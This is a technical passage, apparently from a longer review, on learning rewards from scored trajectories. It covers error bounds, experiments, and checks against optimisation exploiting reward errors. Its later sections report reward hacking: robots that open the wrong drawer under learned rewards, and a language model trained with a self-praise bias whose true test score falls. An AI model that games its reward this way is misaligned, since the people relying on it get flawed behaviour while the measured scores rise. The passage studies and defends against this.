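El Asri and colleagues make stronger assumptions and get an error bound that tightens with more data. They assume that the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution and that the judge's errors average to zero for every trajectory. They first bound the error in each state's reward, then add up these errors along a policy's path.

1. Let e be the excess error, meaning the average squared gap between the true and fitted returns of new trajectories from the same distribution.
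2. Let λ_m be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ψψᵀ over trajectories. It measures how much the accrued features vary in the direction where they vary least. The squared distance between the true and fitted weights is at most e/λ_m.
3. Choose a distribution ν over states, and let λ_M be the largest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under ν. The average squared error in the reward of a state is at most λ_M times the squared distance between the weights, and so at most (λ_M/λ_m)e.
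4. As before, the learned policy's loss is at most the error in its own estimated return plus the error for the optimal policy. Each of these is a discounted sum of the errors in individual states, and the discounts add up to 1/(1 − γ).
5. A policy may spend more time than ν does in states where the reward is wrong. The concentrability coefficient C_π is the largest ratio between the share of discounted time that π spends in a state and that state's probability under ν.

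Together, these steps give

average squared loss ≤ [2(C_π* + C_π̂) / (1 − γ)²] × (λ_M/λ_m) × e

where the average is over starting states.

The eigenvalue ratio is smaller when the trajectories separate the features better. Suppose ν gives road and mud equal weight, so λ_M is 0.5. If walks A, B and C are equally likely, λ_m is 1.99 and the ratio is 0.25. For the earlier pair of similar walks, with features (7, 3) and (5, 2), λ_m is about 0.006 and the ratio is 87. For walks D, E and F, which all have two road squares per mud square, λ_m is zero and the limit is infinite, which is correct because the scores can't determine the weights.

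El Asri and colleagues note that concentrability coefficients are hard to estimate. But one can choose any distribution for ν. If each state has its own feature and ν is uniform over N states, C_π is at most N and λ_M is 1/N. Their product is at most 1, so only λ_m measures how well the data cover the task.

The last step is to bound e itself. El Asri and colleagues take a result for least squares from *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011). With d features, n trajectories and noise of standard deviation σ, the excess error is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

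σ²(d + 2√(d ln(9/p)) + 2 ln(9/p)) / n

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The squared loss therefore falls in proportion to d/n, and the loss itself in proportion to √(d/n).

This is useful for predicting how much more data will help, but much less useful for deciding how many trajectories to score. The result holds only if n is at least 6ρ²d ln(9d/p), where ρ is at least 1 and is larger if some trajectories have unusual features. El Asri and colleagues used 100 features and between 100 and 1,000 trajectories in their experiments. With 100 features and p = 0.05, the result requires at least 5,900 trajectories.

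The constants in the bound are also large. In those experiments, γ is 0.9, σ is about 1 and each state has its own feature. I estimate roughly that λ_m is 0.05 or less, because a random walk spreads its time over 100 states. Even if the formula held for 1,000 trajectories, the bound on the loss would be above 30, even though no return can exceed 10. Reducing the bound to below 1 would take more than a million trajectories.

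### What the two analyses require

| | Burchfiel and colleagues | El Asri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring errors | Any pattern, none larger than δ | Zero on average for every trajectory |
| Source of trajectories | Any | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Coverage | Small α for the optimal and learned policies | λ_m well above zero, low concentrability |
| Effect of more scores | The limit need not shrink | Loss shrinks as √(d/n) |

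The difference in the first row matters most in practice. Suppose a judge consistently scores as if the penalty for mud were −2 instead of −3. Walks A, B and C get scores of 6, −4 and 0, but their true returns are 5, −7 and −2. The regression fits these scores perfectly with weights of 2 and −2, and a thousand more walks would produce the same weights. El Asri and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to this judge, but Burchfiel and colleagues' limit does. With δ = 3 and ε = 0, it caps the loss at 6 for policies in the convex hull. However, we can't tell from the data that δ is 3.

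When a judge makes only random mistakes, the limit based on δ is too pessimistic, because it grows with more data even as the weights become more accurate. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 3 errors is typically about 1.3 and the largest of 500 is about 3.2.

Burchfiel and colleagues consider a finite-sample analysis impractical because they assume nothing about where the trajectories come from. But standard regression theory has a version for this situation, known as fixed design, which *Random design analysis of ridge regression* reviews before its main results. It treats the rows of M as given and needs only independent errors with a mean of zero. If Δ is the difference between two policies' feature expectations, the standard error of the estimated difference in their returns is

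σ√(Δᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹Δ)

For the clean and muddy routes, Δ is (2, −2). With σ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.57, and the fitted difference of 10.5 is about 18 times as large. If the judge scores each of the three walks ten times, the standard error falls to 0.18. The formula contains no eigenvalue ratio or concentrability coefficient, and repeated scores can be used to estimate σ.

The formula is most reliable for policies chosen in advance. A learner that searches thousands of policies for the highest fitted return tends to pick one whose return it overestimates, so small standard errors for individual comparisons are less reassuring. Choosing trajectories in response to earlier scores also violates the independence assumption. If a learner gets stuck producing uninformative trajectories, as Chen and colleagues describe, n grows without improving coverage.

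### Policies that differ from the data

El Asri and colleagues' limit can be infinite even when the learned reward does no harm. In the earlier example of two gates, the start feature always equals the sum of the gate features, so λ_m is zero and the limit is infinite. Yet the same gate is better under every reward that fits the scores. The limit is too loose because it bounds the error in each state separately, when the learner only needs the totals to be right.

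*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) bounds the totals directly. Suppose trajectories have H steps and returns between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the best-fitting reward from a finite set of candidates that includes the true one. The error in any policy's estimated return is at most of order

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/p) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidates and p is again the probability of failure. C is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that action in that state. There is no eigenvalue ratio.

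For example, suppose every walk passes through a crossroads with two ways in and two ways out. The judge has scored three of the four combinations, which are first in and first out (A), first in and second out (B), and second in and first out (C). The return of the fourth, second in and second out, is the return of B plus the return of C minus the return of A. If the fitted returns of A, B and C are each wrong by at most 0.5, the fourth is wrong by at most 1.5. In Burchfiel and colleagues' terms, the weights on B, C and A are 1, 1 and −1, so α is 3.

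The general proof uses the same idea at every state. Once a trajectory reaches a state, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there, so if the error before or after that state varied a lot, the error in the total would vary too, and the regression would fit poorly. In states that appear often in the data, the error before the state must therefore be nearly the same for every path leading to it, and the error after the state must be nearly the same for every path that follows. States where this fails are rare in the data, and a policy with a moderate C rarely visits them either.

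The data therefore need to cover individual states and actions, but not whole trajectories. If a task has 20 two-way choices and the data come from a random policy, C is 2 for any policy, even though any particular sequence of choices appears only about once in a million attempts.

The learned policy is the hardest policy to cover because it depends on the errors. Small errors in the weights can add up over a long trajectory. With the weights fitted to walks A, B and C, a walk of 41 road squares and 26 mud squares has a fitted return of 5.39, compared with 5.33 for walk A. Its true return is 4, while walk A's is 5, so a learner choosing between the two picks the worse walk.

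A pessimistic learner avoids this by subtracting the margin of error from each policy's fitted return before choosing. The long walk has an α of 14.5, so its pessimistic return is 5.39 − 14.5 × 0.98, or about −8.8. For walk A, it is 4.35. In general, suppose the learner picks the policy with the highest value of

ŵ·μ − α(δ + ε)

This value never exceeds the policy's true return. For π*, it is at most 2α*(δ + ε) below the true return, so the chosen policy's true return is at most that far below the optimum. The guarantee now depends only on the optimal policy's α. If the learner knows the dynamics and has a safe estimate of δ, it can find the pessimistic choice by linear programming.

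Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, used pessimism to handle random errors in the scores. Their method uses least squares to split the trajectory scores into per-step rewards, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty during planning. In tasks where both rewards and dynamics are linear in d features, the loss is at most of order dH³/√n. Ren's limit of order H²√(C/n) also relies on pessimism, so C measures only how well the data cover the optimal policy.

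Ren also shows that a learner given only total scores may need on the order of H⁴/ε′² trajectories to get within ε′ of optimal. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε′². The extra factor of H appears even in a deterministic chain with two actions, so exploration and unknown dynamics can't be responsible. Ren attributes it to compressing H rewards into one number. The size of the noise probably matters too. Ren's scores can be anywhere between 0 and H as long as they are right on average, so their noise can be proportional to H, whereas independent errors in each step would add up to noise of only about √H.

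These results all assume that scores are sums. Ren proves that without this assumption, the learner can have bigger problems than random errors. Suppose a trajectory gets 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the aim is to maximise the chance of a 1. Even with deterministic dynamics and good coverage of every action, a learner may need more than 260,000 trajectories for a 20-step task, because almost every trajectory gets a 0, which doesn't show where it failed. The number of trajectories needed doubles with each extra step.

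### Noisy scores for satellite terrain

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on navigation over a satellite image divided into a 45 by 30 grid. They labelled each square by hand with a reward: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees, with intermediate values for mixed squares. In the first experiments, the learner had five features per square, which were estimates from pixel colours of how much of the square each kind of terrain covered. A random policy produced the trajectories from random starting squares.

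A simulated judge multiplied each true return by a random factor. At the highest noise level, the factor ranged from 0 to 2, so a score could be wrong by up to 100%. After only 9 trajectories, the learned policy still reached almost 0.8 on a measure where 1 is optimal.

The limit of 2(δ + ε) can't explain this result, because if δ can be as large as the largest return, the limit allows almost any policy. The judge's errors cancelled out because they were independent and zero on average, as El Asri and colleagues assume in their analysis. The errors were also smaller than "100%" suggests. The average error was half of the true return, a good trajectory never got a negative score, and a trajectory with a return near zero got an almost exact score.

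In another experiment, the judge rounded each return to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. With 30 trajectories and only five values, the learned policy scored above 0.8 on average. This noise is easier to relate to the theory because δ is at most half the distance between values, which is about a tenth of the range of returns when there are five values.

With about 63,000 image features and the lasso, the learned policy scored above 0.88 after 30 trajectories when the judge's scores had no noise. It still did well when those scores were wrong by up to 12.5%, but performance dropped noticeably with more noise. Neither theory gives a guarantee in this setting. The rows of M span at most 30 dimensions, so the feature expectations of a new policy will almost never be a combination of them, and when they are not, no α exists. A small ε is not reassuring either, because with so many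 features the regression can fit the judge's mistakes almost exactly.

The performance measure makes all of these results look better than they are. Burchfiel and colleagues subtract the lowest reward from every square, so that none is negative, then divide the learned policy's return by the optimal policy's. If the lowest reward is −10, road rises from 10 to 20 and dirt from 0 to 10, so a policy that always stays on dirt has a ratio of 0.5 to one that always stays on road. If the optimal policy's original reward averages 10 per square, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an average of 6, because (6 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.8. A random policy's ratio is also well above zero unless it spends nearly all its time among trees, so 0.8 does not mean that the learner closed 80% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour.

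### More trajectories and more noise

El Asri and colleagues ran two tests on the same 50 random decision problems they used to compare scores with demonstrations. The trajectories came from a random policy and averaged about 100 steps. The researchers repeated each test with 10 data sets per problem. They measured the loss as a fraction of the optimal policy's value and also reported the random policy's loss. These choices make the results easier to interpret than a ratio of shifted returns.

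In the first test, the noise in the judge's scores again had a standard deviation of 1, and the number of trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000. The loss fell towards zero, as the theory predicts. In the second test, the number of trajectories stayed at 500 and the standard deviation rose from 0 to 5. The policies were good when the noise was low, and became worse and more variable as it increased.

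Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the regression harder than El Asri and colleagues suggest when they describe it as 10% of the highest possible return. A long random walk passes through both good and bad states, so its return is usually close to the average. By a rough calculation, the true returns in this experiment have a standard deviation of only about 1, partly because a few walks end early. The noise was therefore about as large as the differences the regression had to detect, and at the highest setting it was five times as large. The same judge's scores would be more informative if the trajectories varied more in quality.

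Both papers use simulated judges that sum the rewards correctly and then add independent errors with a mean of zero. The satellite experiments depart from the theory in one respect, because features estimated from colours can't reproduce the hand-labelled rewards exactly. But neither paper tests a judge whose errors depend on what happens in the trajectory.

Errors linked to features of the behaviour can be much harder to handle, at least when judges compare behaviours instead of scoring them. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges who made such errors and trained controllers for simulated robots on their comparisons. A leading method for filtering out noise did much worse than usual in some settings, and a method with no explicit filtering did better in most. Li and colleagues also found similar patterns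 in the mistakes of language models, so a user who replaces a human judge with a model should expect errors of this kind.

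## Using the learned reward and checking it

A fitted reward affects behaviour only when an agent optimises it, and that agent may move very differently from whoever produced the scored trajectories.

### Giving the reward to a different agent

A policy can fail if its actions start to have different effects, but a reward on states still applies. If mud is worth −3 to the judge, that holds whether a walker steps in it on purpose or slips into it. Each agent can therefore use the same weights to plan its own best route.

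The regression also keeps the demonstrator's difficulties out of the reward. Suppose a tree square has a true reward of −10 and there is no discounting. A robot that gets stuck among trees for 20 steps collects −200 there, and one that crosses a single tree square collects −10. The accrued features count 20 tree squares for the first robot and 1 for the second, so both scores imply a weight of −10 per tree square. A model that predicted the score from whether the robot had entered the trees would mix the penalty for a tree square with the effect of getting stuck.

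Burchfiel and colleagues tested transfer by cutting their satellite image in half. Three demonstrators took turns on the left half. One got permanently stuck if it entered trees, another escaped from trees with probability 0.5 at each attempt, and the third moved in a random direction with probability 0.5 at each step. All three chose the optimal action with probability 0.75 and otherwise the action 90 degrees clockwise from it. A simulated judge scored the trajectories, and the lasso fitted a reward to about 63,000 image features. The learner, whose moves always succeeded, then used this reward on the right half, where no demonstrator had been. Burchfiel and colleagues give the results only as a graph and say the learner performed well after a reasonable number of trajectories.

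The experiment supports the claim that scores from several kinds of robot can be used to train another kind. But both halves come from one photograph, so trees look the same in each, and the experiment doesn't compare the method with any other. The simulated judge also had a fixed reward for trees. A human judge who watches a robot get stuck might score trees lower for that reason, and the learned reward would then penalise trees even for a drone that could fly over them.

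Steps also have to mean the same thing for both agents. A slower robot that spends two steps on each square collects each square's reward twice and discounts the goal more heavily. If the new agent can make moves that the old one couldn't, reward shaping that was harmless for the old one can mislead it, as with the gap in the hedge.

### A shorter conversation and a worse appointment

In 2016 El Asri and colleagues used the method to train a spoken system that books appointments. The scores came from the model described earlier, which they fitted to users' ratings of real conversations from a corpus of 1,734. Everything after that was simulated. A random policy produced 500, 1,000 or 1,500 dialogues, the model scored them, and regression gave a reward for each of roughly 50 to 80 states. A reinforcement learning algorithm then used this reward to train a policy over 5,000 more dialogues.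 They compared this policy with a handwritten one, which always confirmed what it had heard and then accepted any slot that suited the system reasonably well.

| Policy | Estimated score (1–10) | Turns | Recognition failures | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.266 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.878 |
| Learned from 500 dialogues | 8.373 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.796 |
| Learned from 1,000 | 8.424 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.791 |
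| Learned from 1,500 | 8.446 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.790 |

El Asri and colleagues define "task completion" as the agreed slot's value to the user plus half its value to the system, so it is not a success rate. The learned policy saves almost two turns per conversation, but its appointments are worth about 10% less by this measure. They don't report the two values separately, so it isn't clear whether the loss is to the user or the system.

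The learned score weighs the number of turns against the quality of the appointment, so the policy accepts a less convenient appointment when this saves enough turns to raise the score. El Asri and colleagues consider this a better compromise, because long dialogues are known to annoy users. They may be right, but the scoring model had little evidence about this particular trade-off. In the real conversations, the user and the system had only one free slot in common, so users either found it or failed to, and couldn't end up with a less convenient one. The simulations had 30 slots of varying value.

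The estimated score rose by only 0.18 points. Its confidence intervals are narrower than ±0.01, so chance can't explain the rise, but they don't account for errors in the scoring model. Ratings from people who had talked to the new system would test the trade-off directly. If the quality of the appointment matters regardless of the score, the designer can also set a minimum quality and optimise the score subject to it.

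### How optimisation finds the errors

An optimiser selects behaviour with a high fitted return, whether the true return is also high or the fit overestimates it. Suppose gravel squares have a true reward of 0 and a fitted reward of 0.1. If no scored walk crossed more than 2 gravel squares, this error changed each prediction by at most 0.2, which is less than the judge's own mistakes. But a learner that walks up and down a gravel path for 200 steps gets a fitted return of 20, compared with 12.7 for the clean route, so the learner stays on the gravel and never reaches the goal.

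Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a formula for the risk. Suppose a planner considers N plans and picks at random among the k with the highest fitted returns. If σ_e is the standard deviation of the reward's error across all N plans, the true gain over picking any plan at random differs from the predicted gain by at most

σ_e √(N/k − 1)

The table applies this to 256 plans whose fitted returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with σ_e = 0.5.

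| Plans kept | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.9 | about 0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

Choosing more selectively helps at first, but the possible error soon grows faster than the predicted gain. The last row is a worst case, in which the error falls almost entirely on the chosen plan. Real errors are usually less concentrated, but picking the plan with the highest fitted return favours plans whose return the learned reward overestimates.

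Bakshi and Bose measured the damage on simulated robots, with rewards learned from comparisons. At each step, their planner makes 256 random variations on the plan of a policy that imitates demonstrations, and gives more weight to those with higher fitted returns. It plans with the true dynamics, so a poor model of the world can't mislead it. On a running robot, searching harder with the fitted reward lowered the true return from 480 to 262, while searching harder with the true reward raised it from 884 to 980. On a drawer-opening task, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips and agreed with the true ranking on almost 98% of the pairs they could decide. With the reward fitted to these labels, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under the gentlest search and in none under harder searches.

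Increasing the number of labels to 2,000 simulated comparisons made hard search safe on the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319.

Scoring whole trajectories can fail in the same way. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its rewards included one from RoboReward 8B, the model that scores episodes from 1 to 5, and one from Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from video frames. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening another drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training in percentage points.

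| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Anyone who monitored only the success rate would have thought all three rewards worked. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where the share of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer.

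Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result. If training maximises the reward minus β times the policy's divergence from its starting point, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, if β = 0.5 and the reward is 0.6 for successes, 0.55 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.2 for all other failures, successes rise from 17% to 28% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 21%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common, even though the reward ranks success highest, because they score far above the other failures.

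Optimisation can also make a policy worse than before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a judge's scores for its answers to health questions. In one run, they added a bonus to any answer containing self-praise. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on a separate test. Training with the ordinary judge raised this to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. In six of their eight combinations of bias and data set, the biased score kept rising while the unbiased one stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour.

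More data allows more optimisation, but the allowance may grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a limit K on the policy's divergence from its starting point, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Increasing the number of comparisons M from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. The proof assumes that knowing one response's quality doesn't help to predict another's, so the data can only help to pick out the best of the responses already compared. A linear reward with the right features can do better, because scores for muddy walks also help to predict the returns of new ones.

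### Checks before training a policy

The cheapest checks need only the scored data, so they should come first.

**The rank and conditioning of M** show whether the trajectories can determine all the weights. The condition number is M's largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it shows how much the fit can magnify scoring errors. It is 2.2 for walks A, B and C, 87 for the earlier pair of similar walks, and infinite for walks D, E and F. Features should be on comparable scales first, since changing their units changes the condition number. The direction in weight space that belongs to the smallest singular value is the combination of weights that the trajectories determine least well.

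**Residuals.** The gaps between given and fitted scores can reveal a missing intercept, a missing feature or a judge whose standards drift. Plotting them against trajectory length, scoring order, judge and final state helps because any trend suggests a specific repair. If repeated scores put the variance of the judge's noise at 0.25 but the residual variance is 2.25, most of the residual variance comes from something the reward doesn't capture. If the residuals are much smaller than the judge's noise, the regression has probably fitted the noise. Residuals can't reveal that a judge consistently underrates the harm of mud.

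Testing the regression on held-out scores reveals overfitting. A random split makes this test too easy when many trajectories come from the same demonstrator or route, so it is better to hold out whole demonstrators or routes. Even then, a good result only shows that the reward is accurate for behaviour like that in the data. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, learned rewards predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, but harder search reduced the true return by up to 76%.

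An overall result can also hide poor performance on an important kind of failure. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures were about one in six of all failures, so the figure for the rest must have been about 91%. The held-out failures therefore need to be labelled by kind, with a separate result for each.

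These labels can also be used to predict problems before training. Luo and colleagues compare the average score of each kind of failure with the average score of the attempts it could replace. If the failure's average is higher, they expect training to make that failure more common, and this prediction held in all nine of their studies. In one stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would cause problems. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

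Which of the judge's errors training exploits depends on the starting policy as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a language model produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs in which training exploited the judge, the kind with the highest product was the first to spread. The judge's error rate alone identified that kind in only 6 of the runs.

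**Agreement in ranking.** A few terrible crashes can dominate a regression, which then predicts scores well on average but puts ordinary drives in the wrong order. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, detects this. It compares the reward's order with a person's:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

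P is the number of pairs in the same order under the learned reward and the person's scores, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's scores. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the paper's example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. The two rankings then agree on five of the six pairs that these four options form, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

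Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the TAC. Reward shaping doesn't change it either, if the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states and the task continues forever. If the starting states differ, or recordings stop early in different states, shaping can reverse the order in which the reward ranks the trajectories.

The trajectories should vary widely in behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid task, the TAC from 12 trajectories closely tracked the TAC from 1,200, but harder tasks may need more trajectories. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the TAC predicted success reliably only above a certain number of comparisons, and that the 10 collected per round were probably too few.

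People find the TAC useful for choosing rewards. When 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the TAC and 93% with it. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners set the reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The resulting policies landed on the pad 63% of the time when people saw the TAC and 20% when they didn't, but the groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

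*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the TAC instead of training a policy, partly because it measures how well all trajectories are ranked, not only the best ones. But training a policy mostly depends on ranking the best ones correctly, and the TAC barely changes when they are misordered. With 12 trajectories there are 66 pairs, so swapping the top two in an otherwise correct ranking only lowers the TAC from 1 to 0.97. This may help explain why R4's reward on Cheetah-run had a lower TAC than a rival method's but trained a better policy. A high TAC is therefore not enough to accept a reward, although a low one is a good reason to reject it.

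### Checks on the trained policy

**Distance from the scored data.** This check detects policies whose high fitted return depends on extrapolation. With linear rewards, α gives a worst-case margin for any policy within reach of the data. If the judge's errors are independent, the earlier standard-error formula also works for a single policy, with μ in place of Δ. After walks A, B and C, with σ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.5 for walk A, 0.9 for the clean route and 4.5 for the earlier walk of 41 road and 26 mud squares.

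For neural networks, a common measure is how far the policy diverges from the one that produced the data. The safe amount of divergence depends on the reward's errors, which Bakshi and Bose recommend measuring on the new planner's own proposals. Their safest method uses 100 ranked pairs of proposals to decide how hard to search. On the drawer and plate tasks, it kept 86–94% of the starting policy's return, so it prevented a collapse but didn't improve on the starting policy. It also can't detect an error in the reward if the person ranking the pairs makes the same error.

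A distance measure based on features cannot detect anything the features leave out. For example, a robot can stay close to the data on every recorded feature and still knock over a vase.

**Fresh scores.** The most direct test is to run the policy, in simulation or under supervision, and have the judge score the resulting trajectories. If the policy is exploiting the learned reward, the fitted returns will be well above the new scores. The judge shouldn't know which trajectories are new, and the set should include some old ones to reveal any drift in the judge's scoring. The new policy's scores should also be compared with those of the policy it would replace, since its return can be poor even if the learned reward predicts it accurately.

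If the fitted returns are too high, the new trajectories are added to the data and the regression is run again. These trajectories are often the most informative. For example, if the judge scores the 200-step gravel walk within half a point of 0, that score alone implies a gravel reward within 0.0025 of zero. All the earlier walks together did not reveal an error of 0.1. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most.

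The new reward will also have errors, so training, scoring and refitting have to be repeated until the fitted returns match fresh scores. If the agent learns from stored experience, the stored rewards also need to be recalculated after each refit, as in R4, or the agent will keep learning from the old reward's errors.

A few good trajectories can't rule out rare failures. If 20 fresh trajectories contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If 60 contain none, the limit is about 5%. The judge also has to be able to see the failure. For the appointment system, that means asking users about the appointment as well as the conversation, preferably after the appointment has taken place.
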